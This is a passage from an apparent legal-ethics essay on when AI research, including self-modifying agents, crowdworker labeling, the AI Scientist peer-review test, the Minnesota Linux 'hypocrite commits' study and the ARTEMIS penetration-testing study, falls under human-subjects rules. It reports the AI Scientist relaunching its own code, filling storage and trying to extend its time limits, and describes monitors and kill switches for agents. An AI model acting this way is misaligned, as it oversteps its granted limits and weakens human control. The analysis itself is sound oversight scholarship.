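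If the laboratory can identify people from the logs it receives, those people are human subjects. Category 4 still exempts the research if the investigators record the information without identifiers, do not contact the users and do not try to re-identify them. The laboratory may therefore see names but may not keep a record that links them to the data.

A self-modifying agent makes that condition harder to meet because it writes notes and instructions for later versions of itself, and it could copy a user's name into them as an example. The archive would then keep the name in every descendant that inherited the text. A laboratory that relies on this exemption should check what both the agent and the researchers write down.

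Suppose instead that the laboratory keeps the identifiers, perhaps to follow each user's progress over the year. Because the logs are not public, category 4 then applies only if the project fits one of its narrower provisions. One covers health information that federal privacy rules already regulate, and another covers certain government data that federal agencies study or have others study for them. Without an exemption, a board must review the project, probably by the expedited procedure, in which one or more experienced members act for the whole board. Pratt puts a comparable study, on how AI could improve replies to patients' messages, under expedited review.

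### Lawful research with little checking

SACHRP explained in 2022 that much AI research reuses data collected for another reason. The original collection was not research, and the reuse often falls under exemption category 4. Studies still need review only if their data are private, readily identifiable and outside the other privacy laws that the exemption recognizes.

Even these studies get a fairly light review. SACHRP expected boards to classify most of them as minimal risk, because collecting and using data has become part of everyday life. The studies would then qualify for expedited review and very probably for a waiver of consent, since researchers could not practicably ask everyone in a large dataset. The remaining protections would mostly concern privacy and fair selection of subjects. Boards would also tend to leave out harms to groups, because they are limited in what they may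 consider.

The committee concluded that much AI research complies with the rule but does not necessarily protect people adequately. The exemptions date from before large-scale AI, when researchers more often analyzed a dataset on its own. Removing names gave reasonable protection then, but researchers can now combine datasets and work out whose records they hold. Patients also cannot get medical care without creating the records that researchers later reuse.

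HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires agencies to reexamine the meaning of "identifiable private information" within a year and at least every four years after that. SACHRP called the reexamination overdue. It noted that technical methods can make anonymity much more robust, but that researchers are unlikely to adopt them unless regulators insist, because they are complex and often make the data less useful.

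The exemptions trade some of each person's control over their data for knowledge that benefits everyone. SACHRP did not say that they were necessarily wrong, and it did not try to measure how often people are harmed as a result. The committee's argument is persuasive for stored conversations, where users may have confided something and may never learn about the research.

### Paid workers who label data

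The laboratory now hires crowdworkers through an online platform to mark whether each bug report describes a real fault, and it uses their answers to score the agent. The laboratory communicates with them and uses what they provide, so it interacts with them in the rule's sense. Whether they are subjects depends on how one reads the disputed words "about whom".

Kaushik and colleagues begin with studies in which crowdworkers clearly are subjects. In one experiment, researchers paid workers 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and offered a second group another 15 cents for every question that fooled an AI model. They compared the groups' questions to see how the arrangement affected the workers' behavior. In another study, workers each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers analyzed how deception varied with age and gender. In both studies, the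 researchers obtained information about the workers and used it to reach a general conclusion.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that ordinary labeling is different. They point out that researchers often do the same job themselves. Some teams have hired crowdworkers to highlight the passages that justify a label, while others have highlighted the passages on their own. Because the task is the same, they argue, the researchers and the workers should either all be subjects or all be part of the research team.

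The second step is to show that these workers belong to the research team. A researcher who labels data does not seem to be experimenting on herself. Although the labels come from her, they describe the text, and the team uses them to build the study materials. If supplying useful information made someone a subject, every scientist who answered a colleague's question would be one, which Kaushik and colleagues consider absurd. The laboratory holds some facts about its workers, such as payment details, but does not use them in its findings about the agent.

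Review boards have not settled on this reading. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College under which interviews about things, products or policies may not count as human-subjects research. Under Loyola University's guidance, the answer depends only on whether the researchers will publish the data and whether they interact with participants or use private information about them. The laboratory's labelers would probably be subjects at Loyola but not at Whittier.

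McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, sees a strong case for including crowdworkers in research oversight because it could protect their wellbeing. Kaushik and colleagues agree that the workers need protection but would provide it through employment and workplace rules. For routine labeling, their reading of the definition is better, but it leaves workers dependent on other laws, and the Common Rule does not ensure that those laws are adequate.

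The workers become subjects if the laboratory studies them, for instance by testing whether they label more accurately when the agent explains its reasoning. Category 3 would probably exempt a short experiment of that kind with consenting adults. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) describes the category as meant for research where IRB review would add little protection. The category would not cover a study of how workers react to writing abusive messages, because the investigators would have reason to expect the task to offend them.

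Published papers rarely show which of these decisions anyone made. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count in which 14 of 703 crowdsourcing papers at leading language-technology conferences from 2015 to 2020 mentioned IRB review or an exemption. McKee used a language model to check papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, between 2021 and 2023. About 9% of them collected new data from people, and about a quarter of those reported an independent ethics review (53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI). These figures don't measure compliance, because some authors may have obtained a review without mentioning it.

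### One study divided into two

Kaushik and colleagues also found that research on workers can avoid review if it is split between two teams. Suppose a laboratory collects labels, uses them only to score the agent, and releases the dataset with a random code in place of each worker's name. The workers are not subjects, because the laboratory has analyzed nothing about them. A second team then downloads the data and studies how the workers differ from one another. Its project has no human subjects either, because it has contacted nobody and has no identifiable information. A single team that did all of this in one study would need to go to the IRB.

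Several teams have paid crowdworkers to write material for language tasks and published it with anonymous worker codes. Other researchers then used the datasets to train models that predicted which worker had written a given text. Kaushik and colleagues do not accuse anyone of evading review, and machine learning researchers often think of new questions after the data exist. But no board would have checked how the original teams treated the workers, and removing names afterward does not make up for that.

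Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the definition, so that a researcher who obtains information about people through contact and then publishes it would have human subjects even without analyzing it. A single team could still avoid the amended rule by keeping the data and submitting two separate protocols. They therefore also want boards to consider a laboratory's related studies together, which would require the laboratory to predict more of its future questions than it usually can.

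### Experts who grade the agent's output

In the fourth case, experienced programmers read the agent's repairs and score them for correctness and clarity. Their expertise does not affect whether they meet the definition of human subjects. Kaushik and colleagues' reading treats them as extra staff if the laboratory's own members could do the grading and the scores are used only to compare versions of the agent. An office that counts every interaction would call them subjects but would probably find the study exempt under category 2, because a scoring form resembles a survey.

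The graders are more clearly subjects if their reactions are part of the result. Pratt gives the example of an experiment in which adults talk to both an AI system and a researcher and try to tell which is which, so that investigators can learn how people recognize the AI. It classifies this experiment as exempt under category 3. The laboratory's study would be similar if it mixed the agent's repairs with human ones and recorded how often the programmers mistook the agent's work for a person's. Concealing the source of each repair makes another part of category 3 relevant.

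### Three machine-written papers at a workshop

The AI Scientist is a system that proposes a machine learning research question, searches the literature, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested whether its work could pass peer review, in which other scientists read and score a submission. They arranged the test with the organizers of a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The workshop specialized in negative results and accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

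The team gave the system the workshop's theme and let it generate ideas. People then chose three ideas and picked one manuscript for each, from 24, 7 and 6 finished drafts. They did not edit the text, code or figures. The three papers went into a pool of 43 submissions. The reviewers knew that some were machine-written but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might be.

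One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions. It reported that a method for helping neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts had not worked. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance. The team withdrew all three, as agreed beforehand, to avoid setting a precedent before scientists had settled on rules for such work.

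Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) were less clear about the notice in an earlier report. They wrote that reviewers knew before they started that some papers might be AI-generated, but also that reviewers learned of the experiment only after peer review. The reviewers probably received a general warning first and the details later. The timing matters because they could agree only to what they had been told beforehand.

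### What the ethics approval covered

The University of British Columbia's Behavioural Research Ethics Board approved the study under protocol H24-02652. Yamada and colleagues identify the peer reviewers as the human participants. They report that the reviewers received notice and could opt out, and that the team withdrew the papers. Withdrawal also helped human authors, who were not participants, because a machine-written paper could not take a workshop place from them.

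Their account does not mention the board assessing how the system ran its experiments, though there was much to assess. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that The AI Scientist had "minimal direct sandboxing". In one run it wrote code that kept relaunching itself, and in another it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran past their time limits, it sometimes tried to extend the limits instead of making the code faster. The paper describes these incidents as part of the system's general use and does not tie them to the three workshop submissions. The team now recommends strict containment.

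Shengran Hu worked on both the workshop experiment, which had IRB approval, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose paper states that it needed none. Both projects let an AI system write and run its own code, but only the workshop experiment asked outside reviewers to judge the results. Its approval therefore should not be read as an ethics board's endorsement of autonomous research.

Canadian policy governed the approval. Canada's Secretariat on Responsible Conduct of Research defines research as a disciplined inquiry or systematic investigation intended to extend knowledge. *TCPS 2 (2022)*, Canada's national policy on research with people, counts individuals as participants if their data or responses to the researcher are relevant to the research question. The reviewers fit that description well, because their scores decided whether a machine-written paper could pass.

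The "about whom" problem also arises in Canada. Under the University of Waterloo's *Research or quality assurance decision tree* (2024), people who provide information without being the focus of the research are not participants. The British Columbia board evidently treated the reviewers in the workshop study as participants, although someone could argue that the study focused on the papers and used the reviewers only as a source of information.

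### The same experiment under the Common Rule

The Common Rule did not apply, because Yamada and colleagues list no US federal agency among their funders. If an American university had run the same study with a federal grant, the project would plainly have been research, and the investigators would have intervened in the reviewers' environment by putting machine-written papers among the ones they had to read. It would again have been hard to decide whether the reviews were "about" the reviewers.

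An office that looks only at the study's topic might say it had no human subjects, because it was about an AI system. Kaushik and colleagues' distinction could lead to the same answer, since a review describes a paper rather than the reviewer. But their argument for treating workers as staff depends on the researchers being able to do the same job. Here they could not, because the test needed independent reviewers who did not know which papers a machine had written.

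Each review was also partly about the person who wrote it. The form asked reviewers how confident they were, and one chose an answer meaning they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper. Yamada and colleagues published that review with the reviewer's permission. The reviewers would probably have been human subjects.

Category 2 would be a poor fit, because the study did more than survey or observe people. Category 3 is closer, since the reviewers were presumably adults, they responded in writing, and reading a four-page paper is brief and harmless. The study could meet the privacy condition if the investigators recorded the scores without names. However, category 3 covers deception about the nature or purpose of the research only if subjects agree in advance to take part, knowing that the researchers will mislead them or keep them unaware. If withholding which papers were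 machine-written counts as deception, the warning would give reviewers much of the information needed for that agreement.

The opt-out might not meet Category 3's requirement that each person agree beforehand, because a reviewer who ignores an email has not clearly agreed to anything. One office might count reviewing papers after the warning as agreement and find the study exempt. A stricter office would send it for expedited review, where a board member would decide whether it qualified for a waiver of consent. The investigators could avoid the dispute by asking every reviewer to accept the arrangement before assigning any papers.

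## Agents acting on live systems

The laboratory now gives its agent an account on a server run by the university's computer science department, where students store files and submit coursework. The researchers want to know whether an agent that improved itself on practice tasks can keep a real machine working. The students did not volunteer, and most do not know about the experiment.

### An outage with no human subjects

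Suppose one version of the agent rewrites its code to run several hundred checks at once. The server slows and then stops, and several thousand students lose access on the night a large assignment is due. Some miss the deadline, and a few lose unsaved work. The laboratory's records show the agent's commands, the server's load and the length of the outage.

None of these students is a human subject, because the laboratory learned only about a server and obtained no information about any of them. The rule's definition of an intervention includes manipulating a subject's environment, but even if that covers the agent's accident, the investigators would also have to obtain information about a student through it and then use that information.

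Risk matters a great deal when a board reviews a study, but it is not part of the test for whether the study needs review. The result would be the same if the agent had disabled a hospital's appointment system. Other laws and the owner's rules might still apply, and someone might have a good claim for damages. The people who lost the service are non-subjects, meaning living people whom research puts at risk without making them human subjects under the Common Rule.

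Computer security specialists distinguish three ways to harm information: exposing it, altering it and making it unavailable. When HHS asked for views on revising the Common Rule in 2011, Kenneally, Dittrich and Bailey used this distinction in *Comments To HHS-OPHS-2011-0005* to object that HHS's idea of "informational risk" covered only improper use or disclosure. People also suffer when someone destroys their data or makes a device inoperable. The definition of a human subject has the same gap. It may cover a student if an agent reads their private files, but not if the agent deletes the files without reading them.

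### Reading files and measuring responses

An experiment on a live system can still fall under the rule if the agent reads identifiable private files. While looking for the cause of the slowdown, the agent might open a private letter about a named student's disciplinary hearing and copy part of it into its log. If the agent is the laboratory's instrument, the investigators have obtained identifiable private information, which is enough under this half of the definition. The student may therefore be a human subject, even if the letter goes no further and the student never hears about it, but the students who lost their coursework are still not subjects.

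A review office would probably not insist on this for one stray letter that the researchers deleted. It should take more interest in an agent permitted to search everyone's directories, because that agent will routinely come across private files. The exemption for secondary research might cover the agent's work if the laboratory records nothing that identifies anyone, but the agent's notes count as the laboratory's records. Giving the agent an account that cannot open the students' directories would be simpler and would also protect the students.

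The experiment also falls under the rule if the researchers measure how people respond. For example, they might have the agent slow the server on randomly chosen afternoons and record how long each user waits before giving up. Slowing the server is an intervention, and the researchers analyze the information it produces about the users. The rule would apply even if they did not know anyone's name, because information obtained through an intervention does not have to be private or identifiable. The exemption for benign behavioral interventions would not apply, because the users have not agreed in advance to take part. A review board would have to review the study, and could approve it without consent only if the study met the conditions for a waiver.

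An accidental slowdown would inconvenience users as much as a deliberate one of the same length. Awkwardly, a laboratory may need a review board's permission only if it studies what its agent does to people. A laboratory that counts complaints only to decide when to stop a run can reasonably argue that it is not studying the people who complain, but the definition has no exception for safety monitoring.

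### The Linux kernel study

The best-known dispute over research on a live software project concerned work done by people, not by an AI agent. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately faulty changes to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on servers, phones and many other devices. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, by emailing it to the maintainers of that part of the kernel, who review it and decide whether to accept it. Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor, and Qiushi Wu wanted to know whether someone could get a security flaw past the maintainers by hiding it in a small, apparently helpful repair. They called such patches "hypocrite commits".

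The researchers submitted their paper to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, whose program committee later published a statement on the case. According to IEEE S&P (2021), they sent five patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. Three contained bugs, one was a valid repair, and one was unrelated to the study and sent by accident. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) reports only four, sent between August 9 and August 21. Machek (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, reproduces a list of five messages that starts on August 4, so the two counts agree if the August 4 message was the accidental one.

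The maintainers accepted none of the three faulty patches, although IEEE S&P adds that this was not necessarily because of the hidden bugs. The conference's committee found that the valid patch entered the kernel, but the University of Minnesota wrote that all four patches stopped at the review stage. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, reviewed the university's submissions and found that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main version of Linux, as reported in TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

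The researchers did not tell the maintainers about the test beforehand. In an open letter of April 24, 2021, Lu, Wu and their colleague Aditya Pakki explained that the maintainers would otherwise have been watching for the patches. The three also apologized for making the community a subject of their research and wasting its effort. Greg KH (2021) quotes the letter in full in *Re: An open letter to the Linux community*.

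### When the review board ruled

Accounts of the case can easily mislead readers about when the university's IRB became involved. In *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research*, dated April 21, 2021, Heimdahl and Terveen (2021) promised on behalf of the computer science department to investigate how the research method "was approved", which suggests that someone had cleared the study in advance. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021) reports instead that Lu approached the board after the controversy became public. Readers who know only about the April 2021 controversy would date the board's decision to that month or later.

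The conference's statement resolves this by distinguishing two controversies. The first began in November 2020, when the authors posted the abstract of their accepted paper on Twitter. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two other signatories wrote to the conference chairs in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication* that the open source developers were human subjects, and reported seeing no sign of IRB approval. As evidence, they cited the research group's Twitter reply, which included the words "No, we did not" and called the work a regular bug-patching process.

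The chairs then asked the authors to clarify the matter with their IRB. The authors submitted a determination form, the board found that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. The board ruled after the experiment and after the conference had accepted the paper, but before the second controversy in April 2021, when the Linux developers banned the university.

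The board found that it had no jurisdiction over the study, so it neither approved nor exempted it. One reader who commented on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN, mistakenly wrote that the committee had "issued a waiver".

The finding is also weak evidence of how a well-informed board would classify such a study. The IEEE S&P committee reexamined the IRB documents in 2021 and concluded that the authors had given the board too little detail about the experiment. The committee also called the IEEE S&P chairs' request a mistake, because researchers should get a determination before they run an experiment.

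### Whether the maintainers were subjects

The researchers communicated with living people and used their responses in a paper, so the case depends on whether the information was about the maintainers. An office that judges a project by its topic could say that the study was about the kernel's patching process, much as other studies are about an algorithm. The conference committee debated the question at length without settling it.

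The better reading is that the maintainers were subjects. Kaushik and colleagues distinguish information about a person from information that merely comes from a person. If researchers plant a flaw to see whether a maintainer notices it, the result is partly information about how well the maintainer reviews code. The researchers seem to have recognized this afterward. They wrote in their open letter that they could not yet release the three faulty patches because doing so would reveal who had responded to them, and that they were asking those people for consent. The exchange took place on a public message board, but information obtained through contact does not need to be private for the person to count as a subject.

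This reasoning does not turn an honest patch into an experiment on humans just because a paper later mentions it. A paper on such a patch normally reports what was wrong with the code and how the patch fixed it, and the maintainer's decision is incidental. A commenter under the LWN article thought the reasoning went too far, on the grounds that it would count even these patches as experiments on humans.

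The objection is harder to answer for a self-modifying agent. The laboratory might send the agent's repairs to open source projects and keep the versions of the agent whose repairs the maintainers accept, using the maintainers' decisions to score the agent. If the repairs are honest attempts, those decisions are mostly information about code, and the maintainers resemble the expert graders in the sandbox experiment, except that nobody asked them whether they wanted to take part. If the laboratory is testing whether the agent can get a bad change accepted, it is repeating the Minnesota study with an agent that writes the changes faster. A review office should ask what the laboratory would conclude from an accepted repair.

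Classifying the maintainers as subjects would have given the board a reason to examine the deception and what the researchers told the maintainers afterward, but people who use Linux would still not have been subjects on any reading of the rule. Linderud and Torres-Arias worried that automated systems might copy a vulnerable patch into other versions of the kernel without also copying the later correction. If that had happened, the damage would have fallen on users the researchers knew nothing about.

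### The ban and the argument over oversight

On April 6, 2021, the same research group sent the kernel developers five more patches, from a new project on finding bugs automatically. The University of Minnesota says the group sent them in good faith but concedes that they were superfluous and that people considered them poor. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, took them for a continuation of the group's earlier work and banned the whole university from contributing. On April 21, the department's leaders suspended the research, saying they had learned the details only that day.

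Kernel developers then went back over the university's earlier contributions. In their open letter, the researchers mentioned 190 patches from other projects that the developers were reverting and re-evaluating, and a commenter at LWN noted that the advisory board had thanked 85 developers in its report for the work. So most of the harm to the community came from the loss of trust, not from the three faulty patches. Some of it also came from a misunderstanding. Machek pointed out on the kernel mailing list that there had been no deception in 2021, although a message of April 29 still accused the university's contributors of bad faith. Machek also asked whether the developers owed an apology too.

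Kroah-Hartman objected to the lack of consent. He told Times Higher Education that he had been "researched on" and was unhappy to find out only afterward. He did not accept the board's finding that the study had no human subjects.

Michael Oakes, Minnesota's incoming interim vice-president for research, defended the finding. He had led IRBs at Minnesota and elsewhere for 20 years, and he considered it misguided to apply their procedures to computer science experiments. He thought the responsibility lay with the university department, and that Minnesota and other universities needed to get better at exercising it. But he agreed that the researchers should have asked for permission, and said that Lu had been counselled about the mistakes.

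Oakes has a point about expertise, since computer scientists are better placed than a typical board to judge whether a faulty patch might reach users or how an agent might overload a server. But the department's leaders said they had learned the details eight months after the patches went out, so there was no working alternative to the board. The maintainers also complained about consent and deception, which boards deal with all the time. Oakes observed that social psychology had been dealing with such problems for 50 years. An experiment like this needs both kinds of knowledge, but in 2020 neither the department nor the board examined this one before it ran.

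The classification may also have had legal consequences. Another commenter at LWN said that a National Science Foundation grant had paid for the work. If so, the Common Rule applied, and a finding that the maintainers were human subjects would have meant that the university had allowed federally funded research without a required review.

The authors withdrew the paper before the conference committee could vote on retracting it. The advisory board recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide to good practice for researchers who work with the kernel community. By May 9 the university had apologized again, and Cook (2021) had thanked the university on the mailing list and written about plans for mentoring researchers, in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*.

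### Professionals and agents on the same network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful experiment, in which people and AI agents looked for security weaknesses in a large research university's live computer science networks. Penetration testing is an authorized attempt to break into a system so that its owner can fix the flaws. The paper does not name the university, but most of its authors work at Stanford, and they thank Stanford's IT staff for helping with the study.

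The network had about 8,000 machines. The team recruited ten cybersecurity professionals, paid each $2,000 and asked them to work for at least 10 hours. It also ran six existing AI agents and a new one, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising program assigns tasks to helper agents, and another component checks their findings before submission. The people and the agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours in each of two configurations, but the team scored only the first 10 hours to keep the comparison fair.

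A scoring formula rewarded findings that were technically difficult or serious for the university. The better ARTEMIS configuration came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and 9 of its 11 findings were valid. The cheaper configuration cost about $18 an hour and still beat half of the professionals, while most of the existing agents did worse than most of the people. With ten participants and only two ARTEMIS runs, the exact ranking does not mean much, but the agents clearly could find real weaknesses in a network that people were using. Every professional found at least one flaw that gave control of a system, so there was plenty of opportunity to do damage.

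### What the board covered and what governed the agents

The ten professionals were human subjects. Lin and colleagues recorded their screens, studied how they worked and published the results. The professionals received the ordinary protections for such research. The researchers obtained IRB approval and the participants' informed consent to the recordings, the collection of behavioral data and the publication of anonymized results. They also stored the recordings on encrypted servers and promised to delete them after a set period.

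The agents did similar work on the same machines, and the researchers recorded and analyzed that too, but an agent cannot be a subject. Other arrangements governed what the agents did:

- The university's Vulnerability Disclosure Policy, its rules for people who look for and report security flaws, protected testers who acted in good faith and prohibited destructive or excessively disruptive actions. The professionals had to follow it as well.
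- A member of the research team watched each agent session as it happened, while a member of the IT department watched the network's logs. The team's monitors were computer science students whom the IT department had trained.
- The monitors could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down the machine it ran on or cutting that machine's network connection.

The team also defined in advance two grounds for stopping a session. The first was out-of-scope activity, which meant touching any system outside the approved list, including other companies' services. The second was unsafe activity, which included anything that could cause an outage, destroy data, lock people out of their accounts or trick them into giving up information. Lin and colleagues observed neither, and the university fixed all the flaws before the team published.

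If the team had left out the ten professionals and tested only the agents, the risk to the network and everyone who relied on it would have been about the same, but the study would have lost its only clear human subjects. The disclosure policy, the monitors and the means of shutdown could have stayed in place, but only if the researchers and the IT department wanted them. As the paper describes it, the board's role was to protect the privacy of the ten paid professionals. Lin and colleagues recognized that testing could affect "uninvolved users", but the risk to those users was not the reason the board reviewed the study.

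Some of the users might have qualified as human subjects. At least one of the flaws exposed users' login credentials, and some of the professional testers opened sensitive files. If a tester or an agent copied a named user's credentials, the investigators had arguably obtained identifiable private information. A review office would probably treat this as incidental, because the team was studying the testers, not the users. The paper's ethics statement discusses the participants, the target and the agent, but has no separate section on the network's users. A protocol for this kind of work should state what happens to private information that an agent finds.

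The team lists funding from a Stanford grant and an OpenAI gift but no federal money, so the university's own policy, rather than the Common Rule, probably required the board's review.

The ARTEMIS team asked for permission, which made its test less realistic. The IT staff knew about the test and manually let through flagged activity that they would normally have blocked. The study therefore shows less about how agents would fare against defenders who were trying to stop them. The Minnesota researchers had feared a similar loss of realism. That loss was real, but they had other ways to limit it. IEEE S&P suggested a controlled experiment on a simulated open source project. A commenter at LWN drew a comparison with employers' phishing tests, which someone senior approves without telling the staff who receive the fake emails.

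### The Menlo Report's test of harm

Security researchers had noticed long before either study that research can harm people without collecting information about them. Around 2009 they were debating whether researchers could ethically infiltrate botnets, networks of home computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012) tried to adapt the Belmont principles to such work in *The Menlo Report*, with support from the Department of Homeland Security. They kept all three principles and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest, which requires researchers to check which laws apply and to be open about their methods.

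Their main proposal on scope was to ask whether research has "human-harming potential" instead of whether it involves human subjects. Machines often stand between researchers and the people at risk, and *The Menlo Report* gives examples such as implanted medical devices and the controllers that run critical infrastructure. Under this approach, researchers first list everyone the work might affect, including the owners and users of a network, and then assess the risks and benefits for each group. They also plan for accidents, for instance by keeping a list of people to notify. The student server would call for such an assessment because an outage could hurt the students, even if the laboratory learns nothing about them.

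Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues also argued from the existing rule. They thought "intervention" could include manipulating someone's computer or household appliances, and that the rule as a whole was meant to protect people whom research might harm. That is a fair account of why Congress wanted review boards, but the text is narrower, because it covers people only if the researcher also obtains information about them.

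### What became of the proposal

In comments to HHS on the planned revision of the Common Rule, Kenneally and colleagues argued that officials should judge research by whether it has a more than minimal likelihood of being "human harming". They warned that boards would otherwise excuse studies that could hurt people who only rely on a technology for their personal or financial affairs. The proposal never became law, and the 2017 revision kept the test based on information.

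The Department of Homeland Security funded the Menlo Report, but its *Response to Comments Received for the “The Menlo Report”* (2012) said that the report was not department policy and was not meant to define any means of enforcement. The department acknowledged that someone still had to determine whether interacting with a person's computer, as opposed to the person, was human-subjects research.

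Conferences gave the document more force than the government did. In its 2021 statement, the IEEE S&P committee called the document the standard for ethical computer science research in the United States and found that the Minnesota paper did not follow it. The committee could not agree on whether the maintainers were human subjects, but it had no doubt that the researchers had violated the autonomy of other people with a stake in the project. It reached this conclusion using a test based on harm, after failing to reach one using the federal definition. The conference then planned an ethics committee that could reject a paper even if an IRB had cleared it.

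Other security conferences have moved the same way, but unevenly. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. They report that researchers still refer to *The Menlo Report*, but requirements differ between conferences and change from year to year. When one of the four, USENIX Security, required an ethics section for 2025, it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mostly because the section was missing. Some interviewees feared that heavier rules would lead authors to have a language model write the section.

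Conference reviewers also see a study only after it is finished. Their review can deter the next team, but it would not have stopped the Minnesota patches, and it has no effect on a laboratory that never submits a paper.

### How much a harm test would cover

The main argument against the proposal is that it would require boards to review nearly all computing research. Most software can hurt somebody if it fails or if the wrong person uses it. A faster video compression method might be used in a surveillance camera, and a new method for routing network traffic might fail and cut off a hospital. *Bridging the Distance*, a paper on ethics in computer security research, acknowledges that researchers also cannot easily predict whom their work will affect. A board that had to consider every such possibility would often be guessing and would delay much harmless work.

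Boards may also be poorly suited to reviewing this work. The Department of Homeland Security reported that several commenters on the draft of *The Menlo Report* questioned whether the IRB model suited this field. Kenneally and colleagues, who supported the proposal, told HHS that boards did not know enough about the technology to spot its risks, and that a qualified outside expert might need to do the review.

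These objections are strongest against a test that covers everything people might later do with the results. *The Menlo Report* asks researchers to consider how criminals might use what they publish, and by that standard the base experiment would need an assessment even though its agent never leaves the sandbox. The objections are much weaker if the test covers only the harm the experiment could do while it runs, because the laboratory knows which live systems its agent can reach, who owns them and roughly how many people depend on them. Under this narrower test, someone would have to examine the agent on the student server and the agents in the ARTEMIS study before they started, while the two Gödel Machines, which ran in isolation, would normally need no review. The reviewer could be a board, a department or the owner of the system. In the ARTEMIS study, the university's IT department already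 did much of this review.

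## Agents that contact people or change what they see

The laboratory now lets its agent email programmers, post in their forums and rearrange what they see on a website. This change brings an experiment back under the Common Rule more easily than any other, because information that investigators get through interaction or intervention with a person does not have to be private or identifiable. Even a one-word reply from a stranger with a made-up username can make the experiment human subjects research.

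### When contact makes someone a subject

Contact alone does not make anyone a subject. Suppose the agent announces in a forum that it has fixed a bug, and the laboratory records only that the message went out. The people who read it are not subjects, because the laboratory learned nothing about them. If the agent asks readers which of two error messages they find clearer, each answer is someone's opinion. An office that judges a study by its topic could still say that the answers are about the messages rather than the people. There is little doubt that the information is about people if the agent varies its tone and the laboratory records which tone makes them reply.

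A self-modifying agent needs a score, which may come from people's reactions. If the laboratory keeps the versions of the agent that persuade the most readers, each reader's response helps determine the next version, and the laboratory could hardly deny using that information.

The agent could intervene without sending a message, for example by reordering the search results on the computer science department's website and keeping whichever order gets the most clicks. The rule counts manipulating a person's environment for research purposes as an intervention. The examples in HHS's *Guidance on Engagement of Institutions* include presenting sensory stimuli and "orchestrating environmental events or social interactions". A forum post written to start an argument fits the second example well.

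### Whether software can do the investigator's talking

The rule defines interaction to include "communication or interpersonal contact between investigator and subject". If the agent picks the recipient and writes the message, and no researcher reads it until the next morning, a review office has to decide whether an investigator communicated with anyone.

If an agent is the researchers' instrument, then the researchers have communicated with the people it contacts. A researcher who sends an online questionnaire to a thousand people has communicated with them, even though software sent the emails and stored the answers. An agent differs from that software because it also composes its own questions, but the researchers still started it, gave it a goal and an email account, and will analyze what it collects.

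On the contrary reading, the definition of interaction does not cover a program communicating with a person. OHRP has interpreted "investigator" as an individual involved in conducting the research, the phrase "whether professional or student" fits only people, and "interpersonal" seems to require that both parties be people. Although the researchers wrote the questions in the questionnaire, they did not write the agent's message and might not have wanted it sent.

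The better reading treats an AI agent as the researchers' instrument, so its contact with people counts as theirs. The Common Rule says only what interaction "includes", and it lists communication as an alternative to interpersonal contact. Its definition of intervention does not say who must carry out the manipulation. Researchers who release a persuasive program into a forum are doing something to the people there, whoever counts as the author of the posts. So an office that read "interaction" to exclude an agent's contact would still have to explain why the release was not an intervention. That narrower reading would also let a laboratory avoid review of an interview study by having a chatbot ask the questions. It is most plausible when nobody planned the contact.

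### "Employees or agents" in the federal guidance

OHRP's 2008 engagement guidance explains which institutions have duties when several work on the same study. It is not binding, but HHS says it still reflects the office's general thinking. In general, an institution is engaged if its "employees or agents" obtain data through intervention or interaction with subjects, obtain identifiable private information about them, or obtain their consent.

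The guidance uses "agents" in the older legal sense. It defines employees and agents as individuals who act for the institution, exercise its authority or perform activities it has designated. Its examples are staff, students, contractors and volunteers. A coding agent arguably performs designated activities, but it is not an individual, and the guidance does not mention software.

The guidance is a poor basis for the contrary reading, that a university has not obtained what a program collects because a program cannot be its agent. It applies only after an office has decided that a study has human subjects and is not exempt, so it cannot show that a study has none. It also treats an institution that receives the HHS award for such a study as engaged, even if another institution's staff do all the work with the subjects. A university with such an award would therefore have duties whether or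 not the program counted as its agent.

A closer analogy is the hired survey firm that OHRP discusses in a letter. OHRP would not consider a firm that administers the researchers' survey to be engaged in the study if the work does not merit professional recognition, the firm typically runs surveys for non-research purposes, and it neither administers an intervention that the study is testing nor helps obtain consent. The people who answer are still the researchers' subjects, so investigators can interact with subjects through an intermediary that has no research duties of its own. Software fits that role at least as well as a firm does. The analogy is imperfect because the firm's interviewers are people and usually follow a script.

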